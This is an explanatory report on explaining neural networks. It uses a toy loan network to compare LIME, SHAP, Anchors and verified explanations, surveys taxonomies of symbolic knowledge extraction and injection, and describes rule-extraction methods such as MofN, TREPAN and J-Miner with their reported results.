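# Trustworthy explanations of neural networks: combining symbolic and neural methods, and why verified explanations are hard to scale

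## What an explanation of a neural network must deliver

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers in that chain, adjusting them example by example until the outputs fit the data. The result is often very accurate, but a person who inspects it finds only the numbers. Calegari, Ciatto and Omicini (2020), in *On the integration of symbolic and sub-symbolic techniques for XAI*, point to medicine, finance and law as areas where that is not good enough, because people there expect reasons along with a decision.

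The field of explainable AI (XAI) tries to supply those reasons. Part of it draws on symbolic methods, which work on explicit statements, such as rules or logical formulas, that both people and machines can read. A neural network, by contrast, is the standard example of a sub-symbolic model, whose knowledge is spread over many numbers that have no readable meaning individually.

### A network small enough to check by hand

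A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of input features and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a non-linear function, each class score would be a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant, however many layers the network had.

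Take a toy network for loan decisions with two yes-or-no features. Let x₁ be 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and x₂ be 1 if the applicant has a permanent job. The middle layer has two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output layer computes two scores:

approve = 1.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.5 and refuse = 1.25

| Missed a payment | Permanent job | h₁ | h₂ | Score for "approve" | Score for "refuse" | Prediction |
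|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.25 | refuse |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | approve |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | refuse |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | refuse |

The network refuses the applicant in the bottom row, who has a permanent job and one missed payment. The reason is plain from the table, where a missed payment leads to refusal whatever the job, but not from the weights. A missed payment feeds h₁ with a weight of +1, and h₁ feeds the approval score with a weight of +1.5, so a reader going by those two numbers would conclude that missing a payment helps.

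The size of a weight is not a fact about the decision either. Doubling both weights going into h₂ and halving the weight coming out leaves every score in the table the same, and so does swapping the two units. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that rescaling and reordering are the only such changes within a broad family of smooth transformations of all the weights at once. A layer of ten units already has 3,628,800 orderings, and each unit adds a scale that can be chosen freely. Rescaling doesn't change the product of the weights along a path from input to output, but the ReLU units switch paths on and off depending on the input, and the number of paths multiplies with every layer.

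### Rules and formulas

The same behaviour fits in an if-then rule:

IF the applicant missed a payment THEN refuse.

A logical formula covers all four rows:

approve ↔ (permanent job ∧ ¬missed payment)

The rule is to approve if and only if the applicant has a permanent job and has not missed a payment. It follows from the formula, and a person or a program can derive it without querying the network again.

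Such statements are symbolic under the three conditions that Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*: there is a set of symbols, a grammar allows people to combine them without limit, and every symbol and every permitted combination can carry a meaning. Numbers are symbols too, but the arrays inside a network usually fail the grammar condition, because their size is fixed at design time, and they usually fail the meaning condition as well. The loan network's inputs are what Ciatto and colleagues call a local representation, in which each number measures one identifiable thing. The inner layers of a realistic network tend to hold a distributed representation, in which a number means almost nothing without its neighbours.

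Neural and symbolic methods have roughly opposite strengths. A network learns from data without anyone spelling out the task, though it needs a lot of data. Symbolic knowledge needs few examples or none, but Calegari and colleagues note that experts often have to write it down by hand. A symbolic rule either applies or does not, whereas a network produces graded scores, and a banker could not tell from a score of 1 against 1.25 whether the case was close.

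Symbolic models are readable only up to a point, although readability is the usual argument for using them. Ciatto and colleagues observe that even decision trees and linear models become harder to follow as they grow. Marques-Silva adds in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) that the path through a decision tree, which many people treat as a ready-made explanation, can contain any number of conditions that have no effect on the outcome.

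### Interpretability and explanation

Everyday usage runs these two words together. Calegari and colleagues separate them. Interpretation, for them, is the subjective relation that ties a representation to a meaning in the problem at hand, and interpretability concerns how much mental effort an observer needs to find that meaning in the way an algorithm works or in what it produces. An explanation is an activity: making the relevant details of something clear to some observer. So interpretability is a property that a model has more or less of, relative to a reader, while an explanation is something that somebody does, and an opaque model can still receive one. (Most of the literature also uses "explanation" for the product of the activity, such as a rule or a list of features.)

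The two meet when someone translates an opaque model into a readable substitute. The substitute explains the original only if it behaves like it. Fidelity measures this as the share of inputs on which an explanation or substitute model gives the same output as the network. The rule "approve anyone with a permanent job, refuse everyone else" agrees with the loan network in three rows out of four, a fidelity of 75%, but it gets the refused applicant's row wrong. Fidelity also depends on which inputs are counted. If only one applicant in fifty has both a permanent job and a missed payment, measured fidelity rises to 98%, although the rule is still wrong about all of those applicants.

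An explanation can be global, covering the model's whole behaviour, or local, covering one prediction and perhaps its neighbourhood. The formula above is global, while "This application failed because of the missed payment" is local. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, warn against inferring one from the other, since a feature that matters across the whole model may be irrelevant to a given case, and vice versa.

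Explanations also differ in whether they are built into a model or added afterwards. Some models are explainable by design, either because they are readable throughout or because they contain a network constrained by explicit rules. Post hoc explanations describe an existing model without changing it. Hybrid systems, which combine a symbolic method with a sub-symbolic model, exist in both forms.

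### LIME, SHAP and Anchors

Three tools for explaining a model's predictions after the fact come up throughout this field. All three give the model inputs and examine its outputs, without looking inside it.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It makes many altered copies of one input, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple linear model in which copies closer to the original input count for more. The features with the largest weights in the linear model become the explanation. The copies are random samples, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty that this procedure introduces.

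*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. SHAP reveals an input's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages those changes over all possible orders. Exact values are hard to compute, so in practice SHAP approximates them, often by assuming that the features are independent.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the same team as LIME, produces an if-then rule. When the rule's conditions hold and everything else varies at random, the prediction must stay the same at least 95% of the time. For one model of loan defaults, the rule was that a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less means "bad loan".

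None of the three proves anything about the model, but they can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it depended on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, nearly always under "Atheism". A developer can confirm a lead like that by other means, but someone who has been refused a loan generally can't.

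### Three tests

An explanation of a neural network must be true of the network, use terms that mean what readers will take them to mean, and be usable by the person who receives it. The rest of the subject concerns how hard it is to meet all three requirements at once.

To examine truth, we can compute the exact SHAP values for the refused applicant. The four approval scores in the table come from *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), which presents them as an abstract model with two unnamed features. This report adds the loan story, the weights and the refusal score. If the four rows are equally likely, the expected approval score is 0.75 before any feature is known. Revealing the missed payment first raises it to 1, a change of +0.25. Revealing the job first raises it to 1.25, and revealing the missed payment then lowers it to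 1, a change of −0.25. The missed payment's SHAP value is the average of its two changes, which is zero. The job changes the score by +0.5 when revealed first and by 0 when revealed second, so its SHAP value is +0.25.

A bank that passed on these figures would be telling the applicant that the missed payment had no influence. But the application would have succeeded without the missed payment, and with it, the job makes no difference even to the score. The figures are exact, so the problem is not an arithmetic or sampling error. Lundberg and Lee prove that their attributions are the only ones with a certain set of desirable properties, including that the contributions add up to the difference between the average output and the actual one. But an average over orderings is the answer to a different question from the one the applicant asked. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the averaging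 but applying it to a quantity based on whether the revealed features guarantee the prediction.

Anchors comes closer to answering the applicant's question. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) used formal tools to check whether any small change to the pixels outside the image regions Anchors picked could alter the network's prediction. In tests over 100 images, the regions were enough to settle the prediction for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. This standard is stricter than the one Anchors is designed to meet, because a rule that holds in 95% of random samples may have rare exceptions, and a formal check searches for them. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) acknowledges that an explanation meant for the neighbourhood of one input will, unsurprisingly, often fail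 over the whole input space.

Some exceptions also involve inputs that would not occur in practice. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports that LIME, SHAP and Anchors all fell short of full correctness on most datasets, and did worst when the check included combinations of features that background knowledge rules out. But some failures are not caused by strict checking. The inventors of Anchors thought it unlikely that two anchors with different predictions would apply to the same case. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats their experiments on income, reoffending and loan data, and finds such conflicts in every one.

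An explanation can be true of a network and still mislead if an input doesn't mean what its name suggests. Suppose the bank never asks about missed payments, and a second network fills in that column from scanned bank statements but has in fact learned to react to one bank's letterhead. "Refused because of a missed payment" is still true of the loan network, since a 1 in that column leads to refusal whatever else is on the form. It is also short and easy to understand. But the applicant may never have missed a payment, and checking the loan network alone would not reveal the error.

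How to test whether an explanation is useful depends on who needs it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's output on new cases. Their 26 participants, all students with some machine-learning training, could answer "I don't know". On the income data, after one explanation, those who saw an anchor were right in 100% of the predictions they chose to make, against 68.3% for those who saw a LIME explanation and 54.8% for those who saw none. However, the anchor group made predictions in only 43.1% of cases, against 89.2% for the LIME group. After a second explanation, the anchor group was no longer more accurate on the income data (87.4% against 89.9% for LIME), but it was much more accurate on the reoffending data. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a harder item, in which participants had to predict the output for an altered sentence. Only 7 of 13 responses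 were correct after an explanation. The anchor depended on the word "bittersweet", which the altered sentence no longer contained, so it gave no guidance.

Making an explanation accurate can make it less useful. For one person whose predicted salary was close to the model's decision boundary, Ribeiro and colleagues obtained an anchor with nine conditions, including country, age, occupation and capital losses. Almost any change to the person's details would have flipped the prediction, so a shorter rule would not have held. The nine-condition rule applies to hardly anyone else, and a reader learns little from it except that the case was borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases, but warn that people may apply it where it does not hold.

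## Choosing how to combine symbolic and neural methods

Someone who wants a readable account of the loan network could search the trained network for a rule, or write the rule first and train the network to follow it. Both methods produce a hybrid system, and researchers have used them since the 1980s. Several surveys classify these systems, but they use different criteria and their labels partly conflict.

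### A taxonomy of 29 methods

Calegari and colleagues first distinguish integration from composition. Integration blends the symbolic and sub-symbolic parts into one model, while composition keeps each part identifiable, as with a network and a rule list that describes it.

Integrated methods fall into two groups. The first combines logic with a numerical model, such as a neural network. Logic Tensor Networks, for example, turn logical formulas into part of the training objective. The second adds a statistical component so that the system can reason with probabilities. In DeepProbLog, for example, neural classifiers supply probabilities to a logic program.

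Composition methods either extract knowledge from a trained model or inject knowledge into a model. Extraction produces rules or decision trees. Pedagogical extractors only query the model and study its answers, while decompositional extractors read its internal numbers. ALPA, a rule extractor from 2015, and TREPAN, a tree extractor from 1996, are both pedagogical. For injection, Calegari and colleagues list only knowledge graph embedding under composition. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Bologna, is in, Italy". Embedding converts these facts into lists of numbers that a network can take as input. KALE, from 2016, embeds facts and logical rules together.

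They also assign each method some of nine goals of explainable AI:

| Branch | Methods listed | Example | Goals assigned to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration of logic and numerical models | 5 | Logic Tensor Networks | trustworthiness, transferability, confidence, possibly fairness |
| Integration of logic, numerical and statistical models | 6 | DeepProbLog | transferability, informativeness, fairness, accessibility |
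| Composition: extraction of rules | 10 | ALPA | trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, possibly fairness |
| Composition: extraction of trees | 3 | TREPAN | trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, fairness |
| Composition: injection | 5 | KALE | trustworthiness, informativeness, confidence, fairness |

Trustworthiness here means being able to rely on a model to act as expected, and confidence means assurance that its answer is correct. People can apply knowledge from a transferable model to another system, learn something about the problem from an informative one, and easily understand and use an accessible one. The table omits interactivity and privacy awareness. Only Markov logic networks, which can answer "why" and "what if" questions, count as interactive, and privacy awareness hardly comes up. Markov logic networks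 are also the only entry that counts as fully transparent, because they contain no opaque component.

Calegari and colleagues mostly infer which of these goals a method serves from how it works, without measuring whether it achieves them. They base some of these judgments on similarities between systems, as with DeepProbLog, for which they refer back to the reasons they gave for two other systems. They also concede that the field has no shared metric for how much interpretability a method adds.

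At least two of their arguments are weak. They write that systems with logical constraints will "behave as expected in all possible scenarios", but by their own description the constraint is usually a penalty in the training objective, which only makes the network more likely to follow the rules. A loan network trained with a penalty for approving people who missed a payment might still approve one. They also credit CILP++ and ∂ILP, two systems that learn logical rules from examples, with transferability, but later say that systems of this type generally do not address it.

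Their software check gives firmer evidence. Among the ten rule extractors, they found an implementation only for ALPA, a plug-in for the data-mining program Weka that nobody appeared to have updated since 2013. For TREPAN they found old C code. Logic Tensor Networks, by contrast, had a maintained and documented library. So in 2020 a reader with an already trained network had very little software to run, even though many algorithms had been published.

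### From 29 methods to 249

Ciatto and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 survey, drop the split between integration and composition and classify every method as either extraction or injection. They searched five academic search engines with five groups of keywords and examined the first two pages of results for each search. They kept papers that described a method meeting their definitions, and followed the references of earlier surveys to find more. This produced 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods.

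The totals show roughly how large the field is, but they are not a complete count. The extraction list omits ALPA and includes standard decision-tree learners from 1984 and 1993, which become extractors only when trained on a network's outputs. Ciatto and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed work published under unfamiliar names, since what they call extraction has also been called "rule extraction" and "knowledge distillation".

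In their general account of extraction, an algorithm takes a trained and validated model and returns symbolic knowledge that reflects its behaviour with high fidelity. The extracted knowledge should also be able to make predictions, so that they can be compared with the model's outputs.

In their general model, injection is an algorithm that changes how a model makes predictions, so that it computes them from given symbolic knowledge or keeps them consistent with it. The algorithm acts before or during training. The counterpart of fidelity is consistency, or how well the predictions agree with the knowledge. People must supply this knowledge in a formal language, and it must concern the same decision and inputs as the model. The loan network could use a rule about missed payments but not one about the applicant's savings, which are not among its inputs.

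Ciatto and colleagues state that injection involves no explanation. It is meant to avoid the need for transparency by making the model more predictable. A bank that trains a network to respect its lending policy can point to the policy, but it still can't say how the network reached a decision that the policy doesn't cover.

Each taxonomy has four main dimensions:

| | Extraction | Injection |
|---|---|---|
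| Symbolic knowledge | Produced by the method: rule lists, decision trees, decision tables or knowledge graphs, with simple or more expressive conditions | Supplied to the method: logical formulas, knowledge graphs or other expert knowledge |
| How the method works | Pedagogical or decompositional | Structuring, embedding or guided learning |
| Purpose | Explaining a classifier, a model that predicts numbers, or both | Improving a model's learning, or using a network to process symbolic knowledge |
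| Data or model | Binary, discrete or continuous features, images, text or graphs | Almost always some type of neural network |

Structuring shapes part of a network's architecture to mirror the rules. Embedding turns knowledge into numerical inputs, and guided learning rewards or penalises the model during training depending on whether it follows the rules.

Some of these categories contain more methods than others. Nearly half of the extraction methods are pedagogical, so in principle they work with any classifier or numerical predictor. But most were designed for tables of numbers, and fewer than ten are listed as suitable for image networks. The great majority produce propositional rules, which combine true-or-false conditions such as "income is above 30,000" with words like "and" and "not". Most injection methods accept only knowledge graphs or propositional logic, which rules out recursive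 definitions, such as defining an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor.

Software has improved since 2020, particularly for injection. Ciatto and colleagues found runnable code for 27 extraction methods (20.5%) and 60 injection methods (51.3%). Most of this code only reproduces a paper's experiments. Reusable libraries exist for 10 extraction and 11 injection methods. KBANN, an early system that builds a network from rules, is one of these methods, though the 2020 survey had found no software for it. TREPAN now has Python code.

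Extraction and injection can also work together. Ciatto and colleagues propose a loop in which a developer trains a model, extracts rules from it, corrects the wrong ones and injects the corrected rules back into it. For the loan network, that might mean finding a rule that approves people with missed payments, rewriting it and training again. This is an attractive way to debug a network, but errors can survive if the extracted rules leave out the faulty behaviour or the retrained network doesn't fully follow the corrections.

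In *Intelligent Agents from Symbolic to Neurosymbolic Systems*, Agiollo, Calegari and colleagues (2026) still organise their account of recent work around the division into extraction and injection. They suggest that software agents (programs that pursue goals and interact with other programs) could use these methods to become easier to interpret and better aligned with human values, but they name scalability and the reliability of high-stakes decisions as open problems.

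### What the research tries to achieve

Hybrid systems have mostly served interpretability, although trustworthiness can also mean fairness, privacy or safety. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker searched more than 10,000 papers from major AI conferences in 2021 and 2022 by keyword and kept 54 in which symbolic knowledge played an active part and trustworthiness was a central aim. Of these, 52 concerned interpretability, one fairness and one safety. The review left out work primarily about robustness, a model's ability to cope with inputs unlike its training data, so it doesn't show how much hybrids contribute there.

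Sixteen of the papers learn rules or decision trees that serve as the model itself. Michel--Delétie and Sarker examined most of the others more closely and judged 24 to be interpretable in themselves and only 8 to add explanations afterwards, with 2 unclear cases. They are sceptical of explanations added afterwards because these may not match the real reasons for an output and could hide a bias. However, a method that builds interpretability in usually suits only one design. Such methods are of limited use to someone who already has a network and cannot replace it.

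They also found little testing of whether the explanations help anyone. They cite five papers with user studies and report that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems. The evidence on accuracy is more encouraging, since many of the reviewed papers reported the best results so far on their task. This counts against the common belief that an interpretable model must perform worse. Other papers fell short of the best results or did not compare their models with opaque ones.

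### Kautz's six classes

In a 2020 lecture, *The Third AI Summer*, the computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed another scheme, which sorts hybrids by how their neural and symbolic parts connect. His first class is ordinary deep learning with symbols, such as words, as inputs and outputs, which includes language models. In the second, a symbolic program calls a network, as when the search procedure in the Go program AlphaGo uses one to evaluate a position. In the third, a network converts raw input such as pixels into symbols and passes them to a symbolic reasoner. The fourth uses symbolic knowledge to produce training examples, such as solved equations from which a network learns to do algebra. In the fifth, rules act as templates for structures inside the network. The sixth places a symbolic reasoner inside a neural system, the reverse of AlphaGo's arrangement. These classes describe a system's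 architecture but don't determine whether anyone can understand its decisions.

### One system under several labels

Surveys classify Logic Tensor Networks differently. Calegari and colleagues count them as integration, and Ciatto and colleagues as injection. These labels are easy to reconcile, since Calegari and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 survey that many integrated systems inject knowledge in some sense. But Ciatto and colleagues list the strategy of Logic Tensor Networks as structuring. In the 2020 survey's description, formulas help to form the training objective, which fits Ciatto and colleagues' own definition of guided learning. They list semantic loss, which also adds logical constraints to the training objective, as guided learning.

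*Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (Gibaut, Grassiotto and colleagues, 2023) compares six models on knowledge representation, learning, reasoning and explainability. It classifies Logic Tensor Networks as "vertical hybrid learning", in which a logic network sits on top of a deep network. In its example, an image detector marks out parts of objects, and a Logic Tensor Network learns how those parts and objects are related while the detector stays fixed. Because the two networks remain identifiable blocks, this use looks more like composition than integration.

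The same survey lists the explainability of Logic Tensor Networks as "knowledge extraction", because a user can query a trained network for a formula's degree of truth. They therefore offer a form of extraction, although the other surveys classify them under integration or injection. In Kautz's scheme, they usually belong to the fifth class. By the criteria of Michel--Delétie and Sarker, they would probably count as interpretable from the inside, at least when the logic contributes to the decision.

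Much of this disagreement arises because some people classify the architecture, while others classify the training procedure or a particular application. Someone who needs an explanation can't tell from any of these labels whether there will be one. Gibaut and colleagues leave the explainability entry blank for three of their six models. They also observe that the explanations that do exist mostly suit scientists and specialists.

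### Logic that reasons about a network

Verified explanations do not clearly belong to any of these schemes. A verified explanation consists of a set of input features and a proof that the prediction cannot change as long as those features keep their values and the others stay within an allowed range. A program called a verifier searches for the proof or a counterexample.

For the refused loan applicant, if we hold the missed payment at "yes", only the permanent job can vary. The network refuses with or without a permanent job, so checking those two cases proves that the missed payment guarantees refusal. An image with thousands of pixels has too many possibilities to list, so a verifier has to reason from the network's weights about a whole region of inputs at once.

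Extraction is the category closest to this use of logic, because it produces something readable from a trained model. Integration and injection don't fit, since the logic neither trains the network nor takes part in its decisions. But extraction isn't an exact match either. As Ciatto and colleagues describe it, extracted knowledge should be able to make predictions on its own, and the statement that a missed payment guarantees refusal can't predict the outcome for an applicant who never missed one. That statement is a local explanation, a type that Calegari and colleagues listed among the directions hybrid methods had yet to explore. Kautz's scheme has no obvious place for it either, because the classes describe systems whose parts work together on a task, while a verifier analyzes the network itself.

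An extracted rule and a verified explanation can have the same wording. "If the applicant missed a payment, then refuse" might come from TREPAN with a fidelity of 98%, or from a verifier with a proof. Only the proof guarantees that no applicant with a missed payment gets a loan, and only within the range that the verifier checked.

### Matching a method to the situation

The choice depends first on whether the network can change. A bank that must explain decisions its current model has already made needs extraction or a verified explanation, because retraining the model with better rules won't explain those decisions. Pedagogical extraction only requires querying the model, but a verifier normally needs the weights as well, unless there are few enough possible inputs to check one by one.

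If the network is still under development, written rules or concept labels make other methods possible. Rules are useful when experts agree on them and can state them formally. Concept labels give the correct value of an intermediate property, such as "red light", for each training example. A network can use them to learn named concepts that a symbolic component can then reason from. Michel--Delétie and Sarker warn that datasets with such extra information are hard to find in large quantities.

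More than one row of the following table can apply to the same network. For example, a developer might inject rules into a network and later use a verifier on one of its decisions.

| What the reader has | Suitable method | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model | Rule extraction: pedagogical if the model only answers queries, possibly decompositional if its weights are available | The model's general behaviour, as closely as the measured fidelity indicates | Cases where the rules and the model disagree |
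| Written rules | Knowledge injection through structuring or guided learning | What the designers wanted the model to respect and, if they measure consistency, how well it does so | How the model decides when the rules are silent, and whether it breaks them on untested inputs |
| Concept labels | A network that predicts the concepts, joined to a symbolic component that reasons from them | How the final answer follows from the predicted concepts | How the network arrived at each concept, and whether the concept means what its name suggests |
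| A need for proof | A verified explanation | Which features guarantee one particular prediction within the allowed range | The model's behaviour outside that range, and whether the input features are accurate |

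## Extracting rules from a trained network

A bank that can't retrain its loan network can still try to recover the rules the network follows. A pedagogical method, which only queries the network, fits rules or a decision tree to the network's outputs. For the toy loan network, four queries produce the whole table, and anyone can read the rule from it.

A decompositional method uses the weights to turn each unit into a rule about its inputs, then links the rules together. In the loan network, h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is above zero only for an applicant with a permanent job and no missed payment. The score for "approve" is 1.5 when h₂ is on, which is higher than the 1.25 for "refuse", and at most 1 when h₂ is off. So the network approves exactly those applicants who have a permanent job and no missed payment. The method finds the same formula as before without querying the network.

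### How the form of a rule decides its length

Take a unit with three inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 2, 2 and 2, and a bias of −3. With k inputs on, the sum is 2k − 3, which is −3, −1, 1 or 3. If the unit fires when the sum is positive, it fires when at least two inputs are on. This is a "2-of-3" rule, an example of an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N conditions are true. In ordinary logic the same rule takes three conjunctions (conditions joined by "and"):

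(a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)

Three conjunctions are easy to read, but a "5-of-10" unit needs 252, one for each way of choosing five inputs out of ten. None is redundant, because each is the only one that covers the case where exactly its five inputs are on. A decision tree for the same unit that tests one input at a time contains 461 tests. A "10-of-20" unit needs 184,756 conjunctions.

Like the 2-of-3 unit, the 5-of-10 unit counts how many of its inputs are true and compares the count with a threshold. A long list of extracted rules may therefore mean only that the extraction method can't express counting. M-of-N rules can express it, but they suit units whose inputs carry roughly equal weight, and an applicant can't learn from "at least five of these ten" which five counted in their case.

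### Reading the weights: SUBSET and MofN

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compares two decompositional methods. Both assume that every unit is almost fully on or off, so a link contributes either its full weight or nothing. This assumption is reasonable for the S-shaped activation functions of the time, but not for ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit.

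SUBSET looks for sets of incoming links whose combined weight makes the unit fire whatever the other links carry, and writes each set as a conjunction. The number of possible sets doubles with every link, so practical versions limit the search. The alternative, called MofN, has six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
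3. Remove groups that can't affect whether the unit fires, or that never matter for any training example.
4. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold and weighted conditions.
6. Simplify the result to plain M-of-N rules where possible.

In their example, a unit has four light links with an average weight of 1.1 and three heavy links with an average of 6.1. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to 10.5, while two heavy links add up to 12.2. If the unit's threshold lies between those sums, the light links never affect whether the unit activates, so a 2-of-3 rule over the heavy links describes it.

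Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two DNA tasks: recognising promoters, the short sequences that start the expression of a gene, and finding splice junctions, where cells cut out superfluous DNA. For promoters, SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, and they matched the network on 87% of the training examples. MofN needed fewer rules than the experts had originally written, and matched the network on 99%. On splice junctions, the figures were 86% for SUBSET and 93% for MofN. A single SUBSET rule was often easier to understand than a MofN rule, but few people would read all 322.

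These networks were unusually well suited to rule extraction. KBANN had built them from expert rules, so their units already had names before training. MofN reused those names on the assumption that training had not changed what the units represented. Towell and Shavlik describe extracting rules from an arbitrary network as extremely difficult.

### Querying the network: TREPAN

TREPAN avoids that difficulty because it does not inspect the network's units. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat the network as an oracle that returns a class for any input. The algorithm uses these classes to grow a decision tree.

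TREPAN queries the network for its predictions on the training examples and uses them in place of the true labels, since the aim is to imitate the network. It can also generate new inputs. To study applicants with a missed payment, for example, it would fix that feature and draw each of the others at random from its distribution in the training data. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN used at least 1,000 for every split. Because it draws each feature separately, some of the generated inputs may combine values that never occur together.

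To choose a split, TREPAN finds the single test that best separates the classes, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N test. It adds one condition at a time, each time either keeping M the same or raising it by one.

Of the nodes it could still split, TREPAN expands the one with the highest score first. A node's score is the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the share of those inputs on which the tree disagrees with the network. For example, if 40% of inputs reach one node and the tree disagrees with the network on a tenth of them, the node scores 0.04. If only 10% of inputs reach another node but the tree disagrees with the network on half of them, that node scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

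A node becomes a leaf, and is not split further, once the samples make it very likely that at least 95% of the inputs that reach it belong to one class. The whole tree stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes (points where the tree splits) in the original experiments.

Craven and Shavlik ran TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data. All figures except the tree sizes are percentages on test data.

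| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Conditions, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

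The extracted trees were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than C4.5's trees on every task. The difference from C4.5 was statistically significant on all tasks except promoters. M-of-N splits account for much of the reduction in tree size on the protein-coding task, where ten nodes with 36 conditions replaced 155 single tests. The networks were small, with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for readability and didn't test whether people understood the trees.

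### Extraction from language and image models

Today's networks are far larger, and their inputs are often text or pixels. A rule about individual features would be useless for such inputs, so recent methods first search for readable intermediate variables and then build rules from those.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from text classifiers built on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. J-Miner translates the model's internal states into words from its vocabulary and treats each word as a variable that is on or off. It keeps the words that best distinguish the classifier's "yes" and "no" predictions, and fits a rule to those predictions. The method is partly decompositional, because its variables come from the network's internal states, and partly pedagogical, because its rules are fitted to the network's outputs. Gao and colleagues tried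 two kinds of rule: a logical formula with at most five conditions, and a weighted sum of 16 variables.

| Task | Classifier accuracy (%) | Accuracy, 5 conditions (%) | Fidelity, 5 conditions (%) | Accuracy, 16 variables (%) | Fidelity, 16 variables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 98.0 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Formality | 94.8 | 91.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| Toxicity | 85.5 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
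| Film reviews (IMDB) | 94.5 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 88.0 | 89.5 |
| Sentiment | 90.5 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 84.3 |
| Sarcasm | 88.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 75.0 |

These are good results for such short rules, except on sarcasm, where always guessing the classifier's most frequent answer already gives 54.8%. But the variables are easy to misread, because when a word's variable was on, the word itself appeared in the text only about a tenth of the time. For example, in a complaint that a film was "soooo bad", the variable "amazing" turned on at "soooo".

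*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) turned the decisions of a vision transformer into scorecards. An image earns points towards "school bus" if it contains enough yellow panel, window row or roof sign, and it is accepted if it earns at least five. Over twenty randomly chosen classes, the scorecards averaged 98.4% fidelity to the transformer, weighting accepted and rejected images equally, and nearly all used four to six components.

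Some methods change the network to get rules out of it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), vision transformers spread information so widely that isolated concepts are hard to find, so a system called NeSyViT replaces the final layer with a newly trained one. Its rules therefore describe the altered network, not the original.

### Fidelity against length

Longer rules can follow a network more closely. Across the six text tasks, J-Miner's average fidelity was 76.7% with one variable, 81.1% with two and 88.8% with sixteen. One variable therefore gives most of the fidelity, and each further gain takes more variables. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) treats the choice as minimising a sum, which is the explanation's disagreement with the network plus its size multiplied by a weight for how much the reader minds length. That weight has no correct value, since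 a developer looking for bugs might accept fifty rules and an applicant might accept two.

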